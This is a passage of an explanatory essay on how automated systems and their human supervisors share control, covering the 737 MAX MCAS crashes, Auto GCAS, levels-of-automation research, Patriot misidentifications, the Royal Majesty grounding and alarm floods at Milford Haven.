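Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both aircraft were 737 MAX 8s, and on both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), which draws on the preliminary accident reports, explains how the design depended on the pilots.

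The MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added MCAS to counteract this. In manual flight with the flaps retracted, MCAS lowered the nose when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, got too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, and a high reading from either could trigger MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

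On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. After two early commands, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command, though they countered the last few only partly.

On the Ethiopian flight, the sensors differed by 59 degrees. After two nose-down commands, the crew apparently used the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric motor. This was the prescribed action, and it prevented further commands but did not undo the earlier ones, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The flight data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before impact. The crew made two short corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

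Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would readily recognise such a movement and take "immediate action" to correct it, which matched the US aviation regulator's guidance. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but it reproduced only the movement of the stabiliser (the tail surface that MCAS drove) and not the sensor failure that would cause it. In the real flights, the bad sensor reading also made the control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately allowed for the effect of several alerts at once. Based on those assumptions, Boeing had classed the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and the class determines how strict the design requirements are.

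The Lion Air aircraft had shown the same fault on its previous flight. That crew used the cutout switches, set them back to normal, saw the problem return, used them again and landed safely. So the supervisor had an action that worked. But the three crews that met the fault each responded differently, and none responded as assumed.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance and Garmin Autoland

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A voice in the cockpit called out warnings and the instructor shouted over the radio three times, but the unconscious pilot could not respond. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft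 recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, which left about three seconds before impact at its average rate of descent.

Auto GCAS applies runtime assurance to an aircraft whose main controller is a human pilot. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it pulled up now, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path would enter a safety buffer above the ground, the system pulls the aircraft up.

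The difficult part was to keep the automatic pull-up from starting too early. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground from various angles and started a recovery when they felt they had to. From the results, engineers decided that an automatic pull-up would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when pulling up could still avoid the ground. By then, a pilot who was aware of the danger would already have turned away.

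According to the US Air Force, the system had made 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure by autumn 2010. It entered service in 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither count is dated, so the lower one may simply be older. Both come from organisations that developed the system. Still, a save is easier to judge here than with most safety equipment, because an unconscious pilot diving at the ground has few other ways to survive.

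Other operators are adopting Auto GCAS. The US Navy will start installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* (2026), and Israel is about to fit it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

In an emergency, Garmin Autoland flies the aircraft to an airport and lands it without human help. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reports its first use in a real emergency, on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers landed near Denver. The aircraft had suddenly lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, according to McMillin's *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization*. Thurber's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*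 (2025) reports that the aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City the next day, so the landing evidently did little damage.

According to heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time*, the pilots put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged. They were therefore conscious and might well have landed by hand, so it would be wrong to count this as two lives saved. The flight proves that Autoland can bring an aircraft down safely outside a test, but one landing can't establish how often it would fail.

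### When the protection itself acts wrongly

Any automatic protection adds a new way for a system to fail, and some of its errors will occur when the operator would have managed well without it. MCAS, which was meant to improve the handling of the Boeing 737 MAX, caused two crashes.

The developers of Auto GCAS ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". An F-16 is rarely about to hit the ground, and a sudden pull-up during aerial refuelling could cause a collision. The system also cannot protect pilots who switch it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make them do so.

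The two systems differ mainly in the limits on their authority:

| | MCAS as first delivered | Auto GCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Bad input | A high reading from either sensor triggers it | Does not act if a supporting system has failed |
| Duration | Repeats after five seconds while the reading is high | Ends as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground |
| Override | Pilots can stop or reverse each command, or cut out the motor | Pilots can interrupt the pull-up or turn the system off |
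| Feedback | Crews had several alerts and no tool for finding the best response | Tells the pilot when it starts and stops |

MCAS had an override, which shows that an override alone is a weak safeguard. Pilots first have to understand what is happening, and they may have to repeat the override until they are exhausted or distracted. The other limits work without pilot action. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed a difference of 20 or 59 degrees immediately. A comparison doesn't show which sensor is right, so the software would have to turn itself off or check a third one. Turning itself off is acceptable if the pilots can fly without the function. A cap on the total movement would have helped even if the software had relied on the wrong sensor, because the pilots would have kept enough control to fly level.

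Every limit removes some protection. Auto GCAS is inactive during landing and at very low speeds, and pilots can choose a mode with thinner buffers for low flying. A pilot who turns the system off and then faints will hit the ground. How strict the limits should be depends on which error is worse. Hobbs and colleagues compare Auto GCAS with lift doors, which should reopen at the slightest sign of a person because a false alarm does almost no harm.

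An override is useful when the person has time to judge whether the machine is wrong. Nobody can do that reliably with a second and a half left, so the automatic action has to be tolerable even when it is mistaken. The Auto GCAS pull-up is brief, and it is the recovery that pilots learn in training, which made them more willing to trust it.

All of this works best when the limit is on something a simple device can measure, like height above the ground or the temperature of a reactor. A limit like "do not pass a school bus that is loading children" is harder to enforce. Braking is easy, but to brake at the right time, the monitor has to recognise the bus, its lights and its stop arms, which takes software about as complicated as the software it checks. A second recognition system built separately would help, though the same glare or passing van may make both fail. For hazards like this, designers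 have to rely on lower speeds, a strong bias towards staying stopped, and a person whose judgement adds something the machine lacks.

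## Deciding which tasks to automate

When no automatic device can recognise a hazard reliably, a person has to do part of the job, and the designer has to decide which part. Bainbridge complained that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. Researchers began looking for a better rule before she wrote, and they still disagree about how far the evidence supports one.

### From lists to stages

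The oldest method is to list what people and machines each do better, then give each task to whichever is better at it. In 1951 a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts drew up such a list while working on air traffic control. They rated people better at noticing patterns, improvising and using judgement, and machines better at speed, force, repetition and calculation. Engineers nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at".

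Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, object that this treats people and machines as interchangeable parts. If software takes over routing the warehouse robots, someone now has to set up the software, work out why it chose an odd route and notice when it is wrong. Comparing how well people and software plan routes doesn't show how well anyone will do these new tasks. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and machines work well together.

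The lists also need data that hardly anyone has. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning cite a reviewer who pointed out in 1985 that designers would need large amounts of human performance data, calibrated to the conditions of each new design. He doubted that such data would ever exist, and Jamieson and Skraaning think he has been proved right.

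Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided tasks up differently. Their model has four stages, and the machine can do more or less of the work in each. Here is how it applies to a traffic jam among the warehouse robots:

| Stage | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Software highlights stopped robots on the full floor map | Software shows only the robots it considers relevant |
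| Analysing information | Software lists possible causes of the jam | Software names the cause and predicts how the jam will spread |
| Choosing an action | Software offers several new routes | Software picks one |
| Carrying it out | Supervisor sends the new route to each robot | Software reroutes all the robots itself |

A stage can have many levels of automation. In 1978, Sheridan and a colleague had already described a scale of levels for choosing an action. At a low level, the computer offers a selection of options. At a higher level, it picks one and may carry it out unless the person vetoes it, and at the highest level it decides by itself.

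Each stage can be automated largely independently of the others. In a hospital, software could make the whole diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment to a doctor, or the reverse.

A design has a higher degree of automation if the machine works at a higher level within a stage, takes on later stages, or both. This definition ranks only some pairs of designs. Suppose one system diagnoses jams completely and leaves the routes to the supervisor, while another only lists possible causes but also suggests a route. Neither has a higher degree of automation than the other, because there is no scale for comparing a higher level with a later stage.

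Jamieson and Skraaning think that levels of automation have failed much as the lists did. They cite a US aviation working group, which found that several airlines had started with a rigid hierarchy of cockpit automation levels and later dropped it. Pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features on and off separately, in combinations that don't form a hierarchy. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* describes the two researchers' attempt to calculate how automated six realistic nuclear plant scenarios had been. They could get almost any classification they liked by changing how they counted the activity of controllers, protections and automatic programs.

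These are good reasons not to sum up a complicated system in one number. The four stages are still a useful checklist, because a designer who uses them has to specify which parts of handling a jam the software does.

### What 18 experiments found

A higher degree of automation may help while the machine works but hurt when it fails, which would force designers to make a trade-off. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence for it is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation.

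The experiments measured different things, such as the time taken to identify a fault or the accuracy of a decision, so the researchers used ranks. Within each experiment, they ranked the designs by degree of automation, with manual work at the bottom. They also ranked the designs by results, treating two designs as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant.

They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. It compares every possible pair of designs and counts how often the more automated one scored higher and how often it scored lower, with an adjustment for ties. A value of +1 means that more automation always went with a higher score, and −1 that it always went with a lower one. A high score is good for performance and situation awareness but bad for workload, so a negative value for workload means that people found the work less demanding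 with more automation. Finally, they averaged the values across experiments:

| Outcome | Average correlation with degree of automation | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | +.51 | 16 |
| Manual performance after the automation fails | −.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −.29 | 11 |
| Workload, as people rated it | −.24 | 12 |

The first result is the best supported. The other three are in the predicted direction, but the evidence for them is weak. Situation awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The workload result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

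The ranking method loses a lot of information. A design that slows people's response to a failure by a tenth of a second counts the same as one that slows it by ten seconds, provided both differences are significant. Small experiments tend to produce ties, even when the real difference is large. One of the 18 experiments tested air traffic controllers with an aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft. When the aid was unreliable, they tended to do worse with it than by hand, but the difference was not significant, so it counted as no effect. The correlations therefore show the direction of the trade-off but not how much performance a designer would lose.

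### The line between analysing and choosing

Onnasch and colleagues also looked for a point where the trade-off gets steeper. They selected six experiments that compared a design that only helped people understand the situation with one that also helped them choose an action. In these experiments, the correlation between degree of automation and routine performance rose to +.68, and the correlation between degree of automation and manual performance after a failure fell to −.90.

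They reason that people who choose actions themselves have to keep track of what is going on, so they are better prepared when the automation fails. If taking over by hand is a serious concern, they recommend that people keep at least some part in choosing and carrying out actions. They found no safe middle level of automation, since each step up seemed to add some risk.

The −.90 correlation is based on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured manual performance after a failure, with correlations of −.82 and −1. Both came from overlapping teams that included two of the four people who wrote the meta-analysis. The researchers also found the boundary after looking at the data, while checking several other explanations, which makes a chance result more likely. Designers should treat the boundary as a plausible hypothesis with a sensible mechanism.

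### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Only four experiments included anyone else, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect on licensed nuclear operators in a simulator of a whole plant.

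Eight crews used a computerised procedure to test the plant's pressure relief system at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual. In each scenario a relief valve stuck open, which stopped the procedure. Further disturbances then made the stuck valve dangerous because coolant could escape through it, so the crew had to block it by closing a second valve.

More automation did not make the crews worse at dealing with the fault or change their workload. Their situation awareness improved, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

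An earlier experiment in another nuclear simulator also did not show the trade-off. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after a failure. However, most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone rather than in crews.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, gave five reasons for doubting the study with licensed crews:

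- A valve failed, and the procedure software did not. Software that helps people manage faults ought to help when a valve sticks.
- The measure of situation awareness asked how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave this little weight.
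- Eight crews may be too few to reveal a real difference.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The first objection is important but only partly right. Automation often goes wrong because something it depends on has failed. On the Boeing 737 MAX, MCAS responded to a false sensor reading as its designers had programmed it to. A stuck valve that halts a procedure is therefore a realistic test of a supervisor. But the crew had a clue to where the trouble was, because the software stopped at the step it could not complete. They would not have had that clue if the software had recommended the wrong step without indicating any uncertainty.

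The objection about situation awareness is stronger. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that plant experts developed their measure for the scenarios and that the meta-analysis also included indirect measures. Their complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't show that the crews knew the state of the plant when the valve stuck.

The two researchers later added data from two more scenarios and still found that the number of crews had no significant effect on response time or task performance. This makes a large effect less likely in that setting. The operators' own reports are harder to interpret, because people may dislike unfamiliar automation without performing any worse.

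The nuclear study is decent evidence that automating a procedure need not make expert crews worse at handling a fault in the plant, but weak evidence about what they would do if the procedure software were wrong. The meta-analysis does cover failures of the automation itself, but mostly with novices.

### What would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would have professionals use two designs in a realistic simulator, one that only analyses information and one that also chooses the action. The support system itself would have to fail, sometimes obviously and sometimes by giving wrong advice. Researchers would measure the same kind of performance before and after each failure, and check what participants knew about the plant when the failure occurred. They would also need to keep failures rare, because people who have just seen one will be watching for the next.

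Finding enough crews is the hardest part. If each crew tries both designs, eight crews give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference between the designs only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences measured for each crew. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 34 crews. Few countries have 34 licensed crews to spare, so several simulators would probably have to run the same experiment. It would help if, before anyone collected data, both sides agreed on the experiment's design and on what result would count against them.

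No published replication seems to meet all these conditions. A related experiment in simulated air traffic control, *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), gave people two aids at once, a lower-degree one that highlighted aircraft and a higher-degree one that did more of the task. People were worse at noticing that the higher-degree aid had failed if the highlighting failed too, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. As with two sensors, keeping a simpler aid alongside a more powerful one can help, but only if they don't fail together from a common cause.

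The result also makes the boundary between analysing and choosing less clear. People over-relied on highlighting even though it belongs to the earliest stage, which is supposed to be the safe one to automate.

### Comparing two designs by expected cost

Designers have to choose before researchers agree. The best choice for a particular system depends on how much each design improves routine operation, how often it fails and how serious each failure is.

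Suppose the warehouse company is choosing between two ways of handling jams. In design A, software diagnoses the jam and the supervisor chooses new routes. In design B, the same software also chooses the routes and sends them to the robots. A jam normally costs £20 in delays with A and £8 with B, so B gains £12. If the diagnosis is wrong, the jam costs £300 with A. With B it costs £1,500, because the robots have already followed the wrong routes and the supervisor has to work out what happened. (All these figures are invented.)

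Let p be the probability that the software gets a jam wrong. The expected cost per jam is:

- Design A: 20(1 − p) + 300p
- Design B: 8(1 − p) + 1,500p

The expected gain and the expected loss are equal when 12(1 − p) = 1,200p, which gives p = 12/1,212, or about 1%. In general, if g is the routine gain and L is the extra loss per failure, the better choice changes at p = g/(g + L).

| Failure rate | Design A, cost per jam | Design B, cost per jam | Cheaper |
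|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | £20.56 | £10.98 | B |
| 0.5% | £21.40 | £15.46 | B |
| 1% | £22.80 | £22.92 | A, barely |
| 2% | £25.60 | £37.84 | A |

Rare but severe harm shifts the threshold a lot. Suppose each failure with B also adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of an injury that the company counts as a £2 million loss. This adds £2,000 to the expected loss per failure, and the choice now changes at about 0.37%, or one jam in 268.

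The company also has to know the failure rate well enough to tell whether it is above or below the threshold. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the company needs about 300 jams in a row without a failure, and for 0.37% it needs about 800. If the warehouse has ten jams a month and the software changes every month, the company will never have that evidence and should probably start with A.

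Better software doesn't automatically favour B. If an update halves the failure rate, but the supervisor gets so out of practice that each failure does twice as much damage, the expected damage stays the same. The correlations in the meta-analysis were calculated from ranks, so they can't be used to estimate this damage. The company has to measure it, for example by giving supervisors a wrong diagnosis in a simulator and timing the recovery with each design.

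Designers can automate a task in some areas and not in others. In a warehouse, the software could reroute robots by itself in aisles closed to people, where a mistake only wastes time, but leave rerouting near the packing stations to the supervisor.

### Approving targets at speed

An experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) supports leaving the choice of action to a person in military targeting, a hard case for this approach. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation, in which a computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release, than under full automation. But response time is a poor guide to whether a pilot would refuse to fire at a target the computer had misidentified.

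That problem arose with Patriot, a US air-defence system. CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017) presents it as a source of experience for the armed forces adopting more autonomous systems. Patriot tracks objects by radar, classifies them and can recommend a launch or fire automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Tornado's identification transponder was apparently not working, and the battery crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

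Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after misidentifying it as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. This approach might suit a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while friendly coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would report about four false missiles in addition to the nine real ones.

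In the Tornado case, a person could still choose whether to fire. But the software had done the analysis, and the crew had little other information and hardly any time to check it. Holding fire was also risky, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed the crew. Keeping a person in the third stage adds protection only if that person can check the second. Otherwise, the crew will mostly approve what the software recommends, and the design will behave much like a fully automatic one.

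A strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026 may have involved a similar failure. It took place during the war that the United States and Israel began with Iran on 28 February, in which Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed old intelligence, unheeded warnings and overreliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and the facts published so far do not show whether the failure was similar.

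Palantir says there is no evidence of a fault in its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike.

Some of these positions are compatible, since software can work exactly as designed on an out-of-date record and a person can approve the result. The figure of a thousand targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average, doesn't show how long anyone spent on the school, because many people may have worked in parallel and planners may have prepared targets weeks earlier. To judge whether human approval was a real safeguard, an investigator would need to know what the person who approved the strike could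 see, how old that information was, how much time they had, and whether the warnings reached them.

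## Showing the supervisor what the machine is doing

People learn about the machine mostly through its displays, whichever tasks the designer leaves to them. A supervisor who can't see what the machine is doing has to guess or go along with it, though even a good display can't guarantee a good decision.

### From situation awareness to display requirements

Each of the three levels of situation awareness corresponds to something the display has to show. Here is how that works for the warehouse robot whose brakes are wearing out:

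| Level | What the display has to show | For the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The machine's state and mode, with the source and age of the data | "Moving, automatic mode, position 0.5 seconds old" |
| Comprehension | What this means for the goal | "Needs 1.6 metres to stop, up from 1.0 when new" |
| Projection | What the machine will do next, and how close it is to its limits | "Enters crossing B in 8 seconds. Reaches the 2.0-metre limit in about four weeks" |

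The forecast in the last row assumes that the stopping distance grows by 0.1 metres a week. A floor map with a moving dot meets only part of the first requirement. The map should also show how long ago the position was updated, in case the robot has lost radio contact.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) describes a similar model for software that gives advice. At the first level the software shows its goals and proposed actions, at the second its reasoning, and at the third the expected outcome and how uncertain it is. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, found the evidence for this model weak and inconsistent, partly because designers had put the same kind of information at different levels. The model is more useful as a checklist than as a theory of what helps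 people.

Some automation can stay out of sight. Skraaning and colleagues cite electronic stability control, which corrects a skidding car without the driver having to know how. Boeing treated MCAS similarly. It considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, but later merged it with the failure indicator for a related system, and the flight crew manual did not mention MCAS at all. However, Boeing was counting on pilots to correct MCAS. If a person has to deal with a function's failures, the display has to show what that function is doing.

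### Freezing a simulation to measure awareness

To find out whether a display works, researchers often use the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley developed. While a supervisor works in a simulator, the researchers freeze the simulation at an unpredictable moment and blank the screens. They then ask questions covering all three levels. In the warehouse, they might ask which robots have stopped, which of them is holding up an order, and which crossing will jam next. They compare the answers with the simulator's record, restart the simulation and repeat this several times.

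The alternative is to ask people to rate their own awareness, as the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) does. This is easier, but people who have missed something don't know they missed it. In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir describe an experiment that used both methods to test a more informative display. SAGAT showed an improvement, but SART did not. They suggest that SART may measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

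SAGAT also has critics, who object that it partly tests memory because the screens are blank during the questions. A supervisor who can't recall a robot's speed may still know exactly where to look it up. Supervisors may also learn from the questions what to watch for after the restart. A related method leaves the displays on and times the answers, but answering then takes attention away from the work.

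Researchers also disagree about whether the scores predict performance. Endsley concluded from a review of studies that SAGAT scores do. A 2021 meta-analysis by Jonathan Bakdash and colleagues, which covered measures of situation awareness more broadly, found only a modest average relationship with performance and a lot of variation between studies. There is no reason to expect a close match, because a driver who understands that a crash is coming may have no time to brake, and a poorly informed driver may avoid a crash simply because no hazard arises.

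A total score can also hide a critical error. A supervisor who knows the speed, heading and traffic but is wrong about the ship's position might still get nine out of ten questions right. It is better to score each question separately and decide beforehand which ones a supervisor must get right.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about ten miles east of Nantucket. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The ship's officers had believed they were in a shipping lane 17 miles away, an error that the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces to a loose cable.

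About 52 minutes after the ship left port, the cable to its GPS antenna came apart. The signal returned briefly and then disappeared for good. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates the ship's position from its last known position, speed and compass heading. The autopilot treated these estimates as satellite positions, so it stopped correcting for wind and current. A wind from the east-northeast pushed the ship off course at an average of about half a knot, which is hard to notice on a ship doing 14 to 19 knots.

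This went on for more than 33 hours. (The NTSB says more than 34, which fits the whole voyage.) Mode confusion means that a person believes a machine is in one mode when it is in another. It is especially dangerous when the machine degrades silently, carrying on almost as well as before. The Royal Majesty had at least eight ways of revealing the problem:

| Cue | Why it did not work |
|---|---|
| Chirps from the GPS receiver | They lasted one second, in the chart room behind the main console |
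| "SOL" (no valid satellite position) and "DR" (dead reckoning) on the receiver's screen | The letters were tiny and also in the chart room |
| External alarm | The receiver had a connection for one, but the installer did not use it |
| A marker in the receiver's data saying the position was invalid | The autopilot's software did not check it |
| The map on the main console | It looked the same in both modes and showed the ship on course |
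| Position alarm | It compared two dead-reckoning estimates |
| Depth alarm | It was set to 0 metres, the harbour setting, instead of the usual 3 |
| Hourly positions on the paper chart | Officers took them from the same GPS receiver |

The position alarm was supposed to catch this kind of error. The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate and sounded an alarm if the GPS position differed from it by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed readings. They stayed almost identical, so the alarm did not sound while the real error grew to more than 30 kilometres.

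The crew had good reason to trust this alarm. GPS reception had often failed, usually for a few minutes, and the alarm had sounded most of those times. The NTSB thinks the officers came to rely on the alarm, which was meant as a backup, and stopped checking the receiver's status. They did look at the receiver every hour to copy down the position, and "SOL" and "DR" were on the same small screen. They knew what the letters meant, but all testified that they had not seen them. In laboratory work reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found signs that people can look at information that contradicts an automated aid without taking it in.

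Raytheon, which made the GPS receiver, expected other equipment to check the marker for invalid positions, but STN Atlas, which made the autopilot, expected a receiver without a satellite signal to send blank fields or stop transmitting. STPA is designed to find mismatches like this, but the more basic mistake was failing to analyse the whole installation. The NTSB concluded that failure modes and effects analysis, the older method, would probably have found the shortcomings too.

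Better displays would not have solved everything, because the officers also neglected evidence outside the ship. The chief officer picked up a buoy on radar about when and where he expected one, but didn't check by eye which buoy it was. It was probably the wrong one, 15 miles from the buoy he was looking for. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, because the GPS showed the ship on track. When lookouts reported unfamiliar lights and then blue and white water dead ahead, the second officer did nothing. The NTSB blamed the officers' over-reliance on automation, the second officer's inaction, the company's training and the design of the equipment.

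Still, several of the missing cues would have been easy to provide. The NTSB recommended alarms that continue until someone silences them, and equipment that compares positions from independent receivers. The ship had a second receiver, which used radio stations on land and showed the correct position at the grounding site. But the autopilot could use only one receiver at a time and did not compare the two.

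A designer could also draw a circle around the ship to show the uncertainty in its position. During dead reckoning, the circle would grow with every hour since the last satellite fix. If the designer allowed for half a knot of drift, its radius would be 12 nautical miles after a day. An officer would have more trouble overlooking that circle than two letters on a small screen.

### How many alarms a person can handle

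The Royal Majesty's officers needed one good alarm. Control-room operators often have the opposite problem, since adding an alarm in software costs almost nothing. Two documents set the usual limits. EEMUA 191 is guidance from a British-based association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation. EEMUA 191 gives these benchmarks for one operator:

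| Situation | Alarms | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, long-term average | More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| | 1 every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| | 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| | Fewer than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | More than 100 | Definitely excessive |
| | 20 to 100 | Hard to cope with |
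| | Fewer than 10 | Should be manageable |

ISA-18.2 treats about one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable and two every ten minutes as the most an operator can manage over the long term. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive within ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. These figures come mainly from industrial experience, so a plant with difficult alarms may need lower limits. If each alarm takes two minutes to investigate, one alarm every five minutes takes up 40% of the operator's time.

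A plant with 140 alarms a day meets the target of an average of one every ten minutes, even if all 140 arrive during a single twenty-minute emergency. ISA-18.2 therefore also recommends that no more than about 1% of ten-minute periods contain more than ten alarms. That still allows about ten such periods a week, probably when the operator is needed most.

### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, and disrupted several of its processing units. Operators spent the next few hours trying to keep production going. A valve that the control system showed as open was actually shut, so liquid flowing into a vessel could not leave by its normal route. The liquid eventually overfilled a drum in the flare system, which burns off excess gas. A pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons, which exploded.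 Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

The investigation by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) found that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion. If they shared the alarms equally, each operator got a new one about every five seconds. Nobody can read, understand and act on alarms at that rate for 11 minutes. Under such a load, operators tend to silence alarms just to stop the noise, and an important one gets lost among the rest.

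HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* criticises the control panel graphics as well as the number of alarms, because the graphics did not give operators the process overviews they needed. An alarm indicates that one measurement has crossed a limit. To discover that a valve that appeared open was shut, someone had to notice that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it. A display comparing the two flows would have made this much easier, even with the valve's indicator wrong. HSE also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, which no alarm system could have prevented by itself.

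### Alarm rationalisation

The usual way to reduce alarms is to review them one by one and make each justify its place. Engineers call this alarm rationalisation. Operators should take part, since they know which alarms they ignore. The steps are roughly these:

1. Agree on what counts as an alarm. In ISA-18.2 it has to signal a problem that requires a timely response from the operator.
2. List every existing and proposed alarm.
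3. Write down what the operator should do about each one. If the answer is nothing, turn it into a log entry or an item on a display.
4. Work out what happens if nobody responds, and how soon. If a person would be too slow, install automatic protection.
5. Set the priority from the severity of the consequence and the time available. A common target is about 5% high, 15% medium and 80% low.
6. Choose the limit that triggers the alarm, leaving enough time to respond. Add a short delay or a margin so that a reading hovering around the limit does not set it off repeatedly.
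7. Suppress alarms that are meaningless in the plant's current state, such as low flow from a pump that someone has switched off, and group alarms that have a common cause.
8. Record the decisions, test the new settings, measure the alarm rate and review any later change in the same way.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) draws some of the same lessons from Milford Haven. It recommends documenting the necessary response to each alarm and limiting the number of alarms to what an operator can effectively monitor.

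Grouping alarms, the seventh step, provides most of the benefit in an emergency. Suppose a radio transmitter in the warehouse fails and 30 robots stop. Without grouping, the supervisor gets 30 alarms for lost contact and perhaps another 30 for late orders. Grouping replaces these with one alarm: "Transmitter 2 has failed, 30 robots stopped." But one of the 30 may have stopped because it hit somebody, so the grouped alarm should include only alarms caused by the transmitter failure, and a collision alarm should still appear separately.

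Reviewing alarms one at a time can also miss problems that arise when many sound together. Each of 275 alarms may have a sensible purpose and a documented response, but they can still be useless if they all sound within 11 minutes. Engineers have to simulate major upsets, count the alarms and see whether operators can find the cause.

### Transparency experiments with nuclear crews

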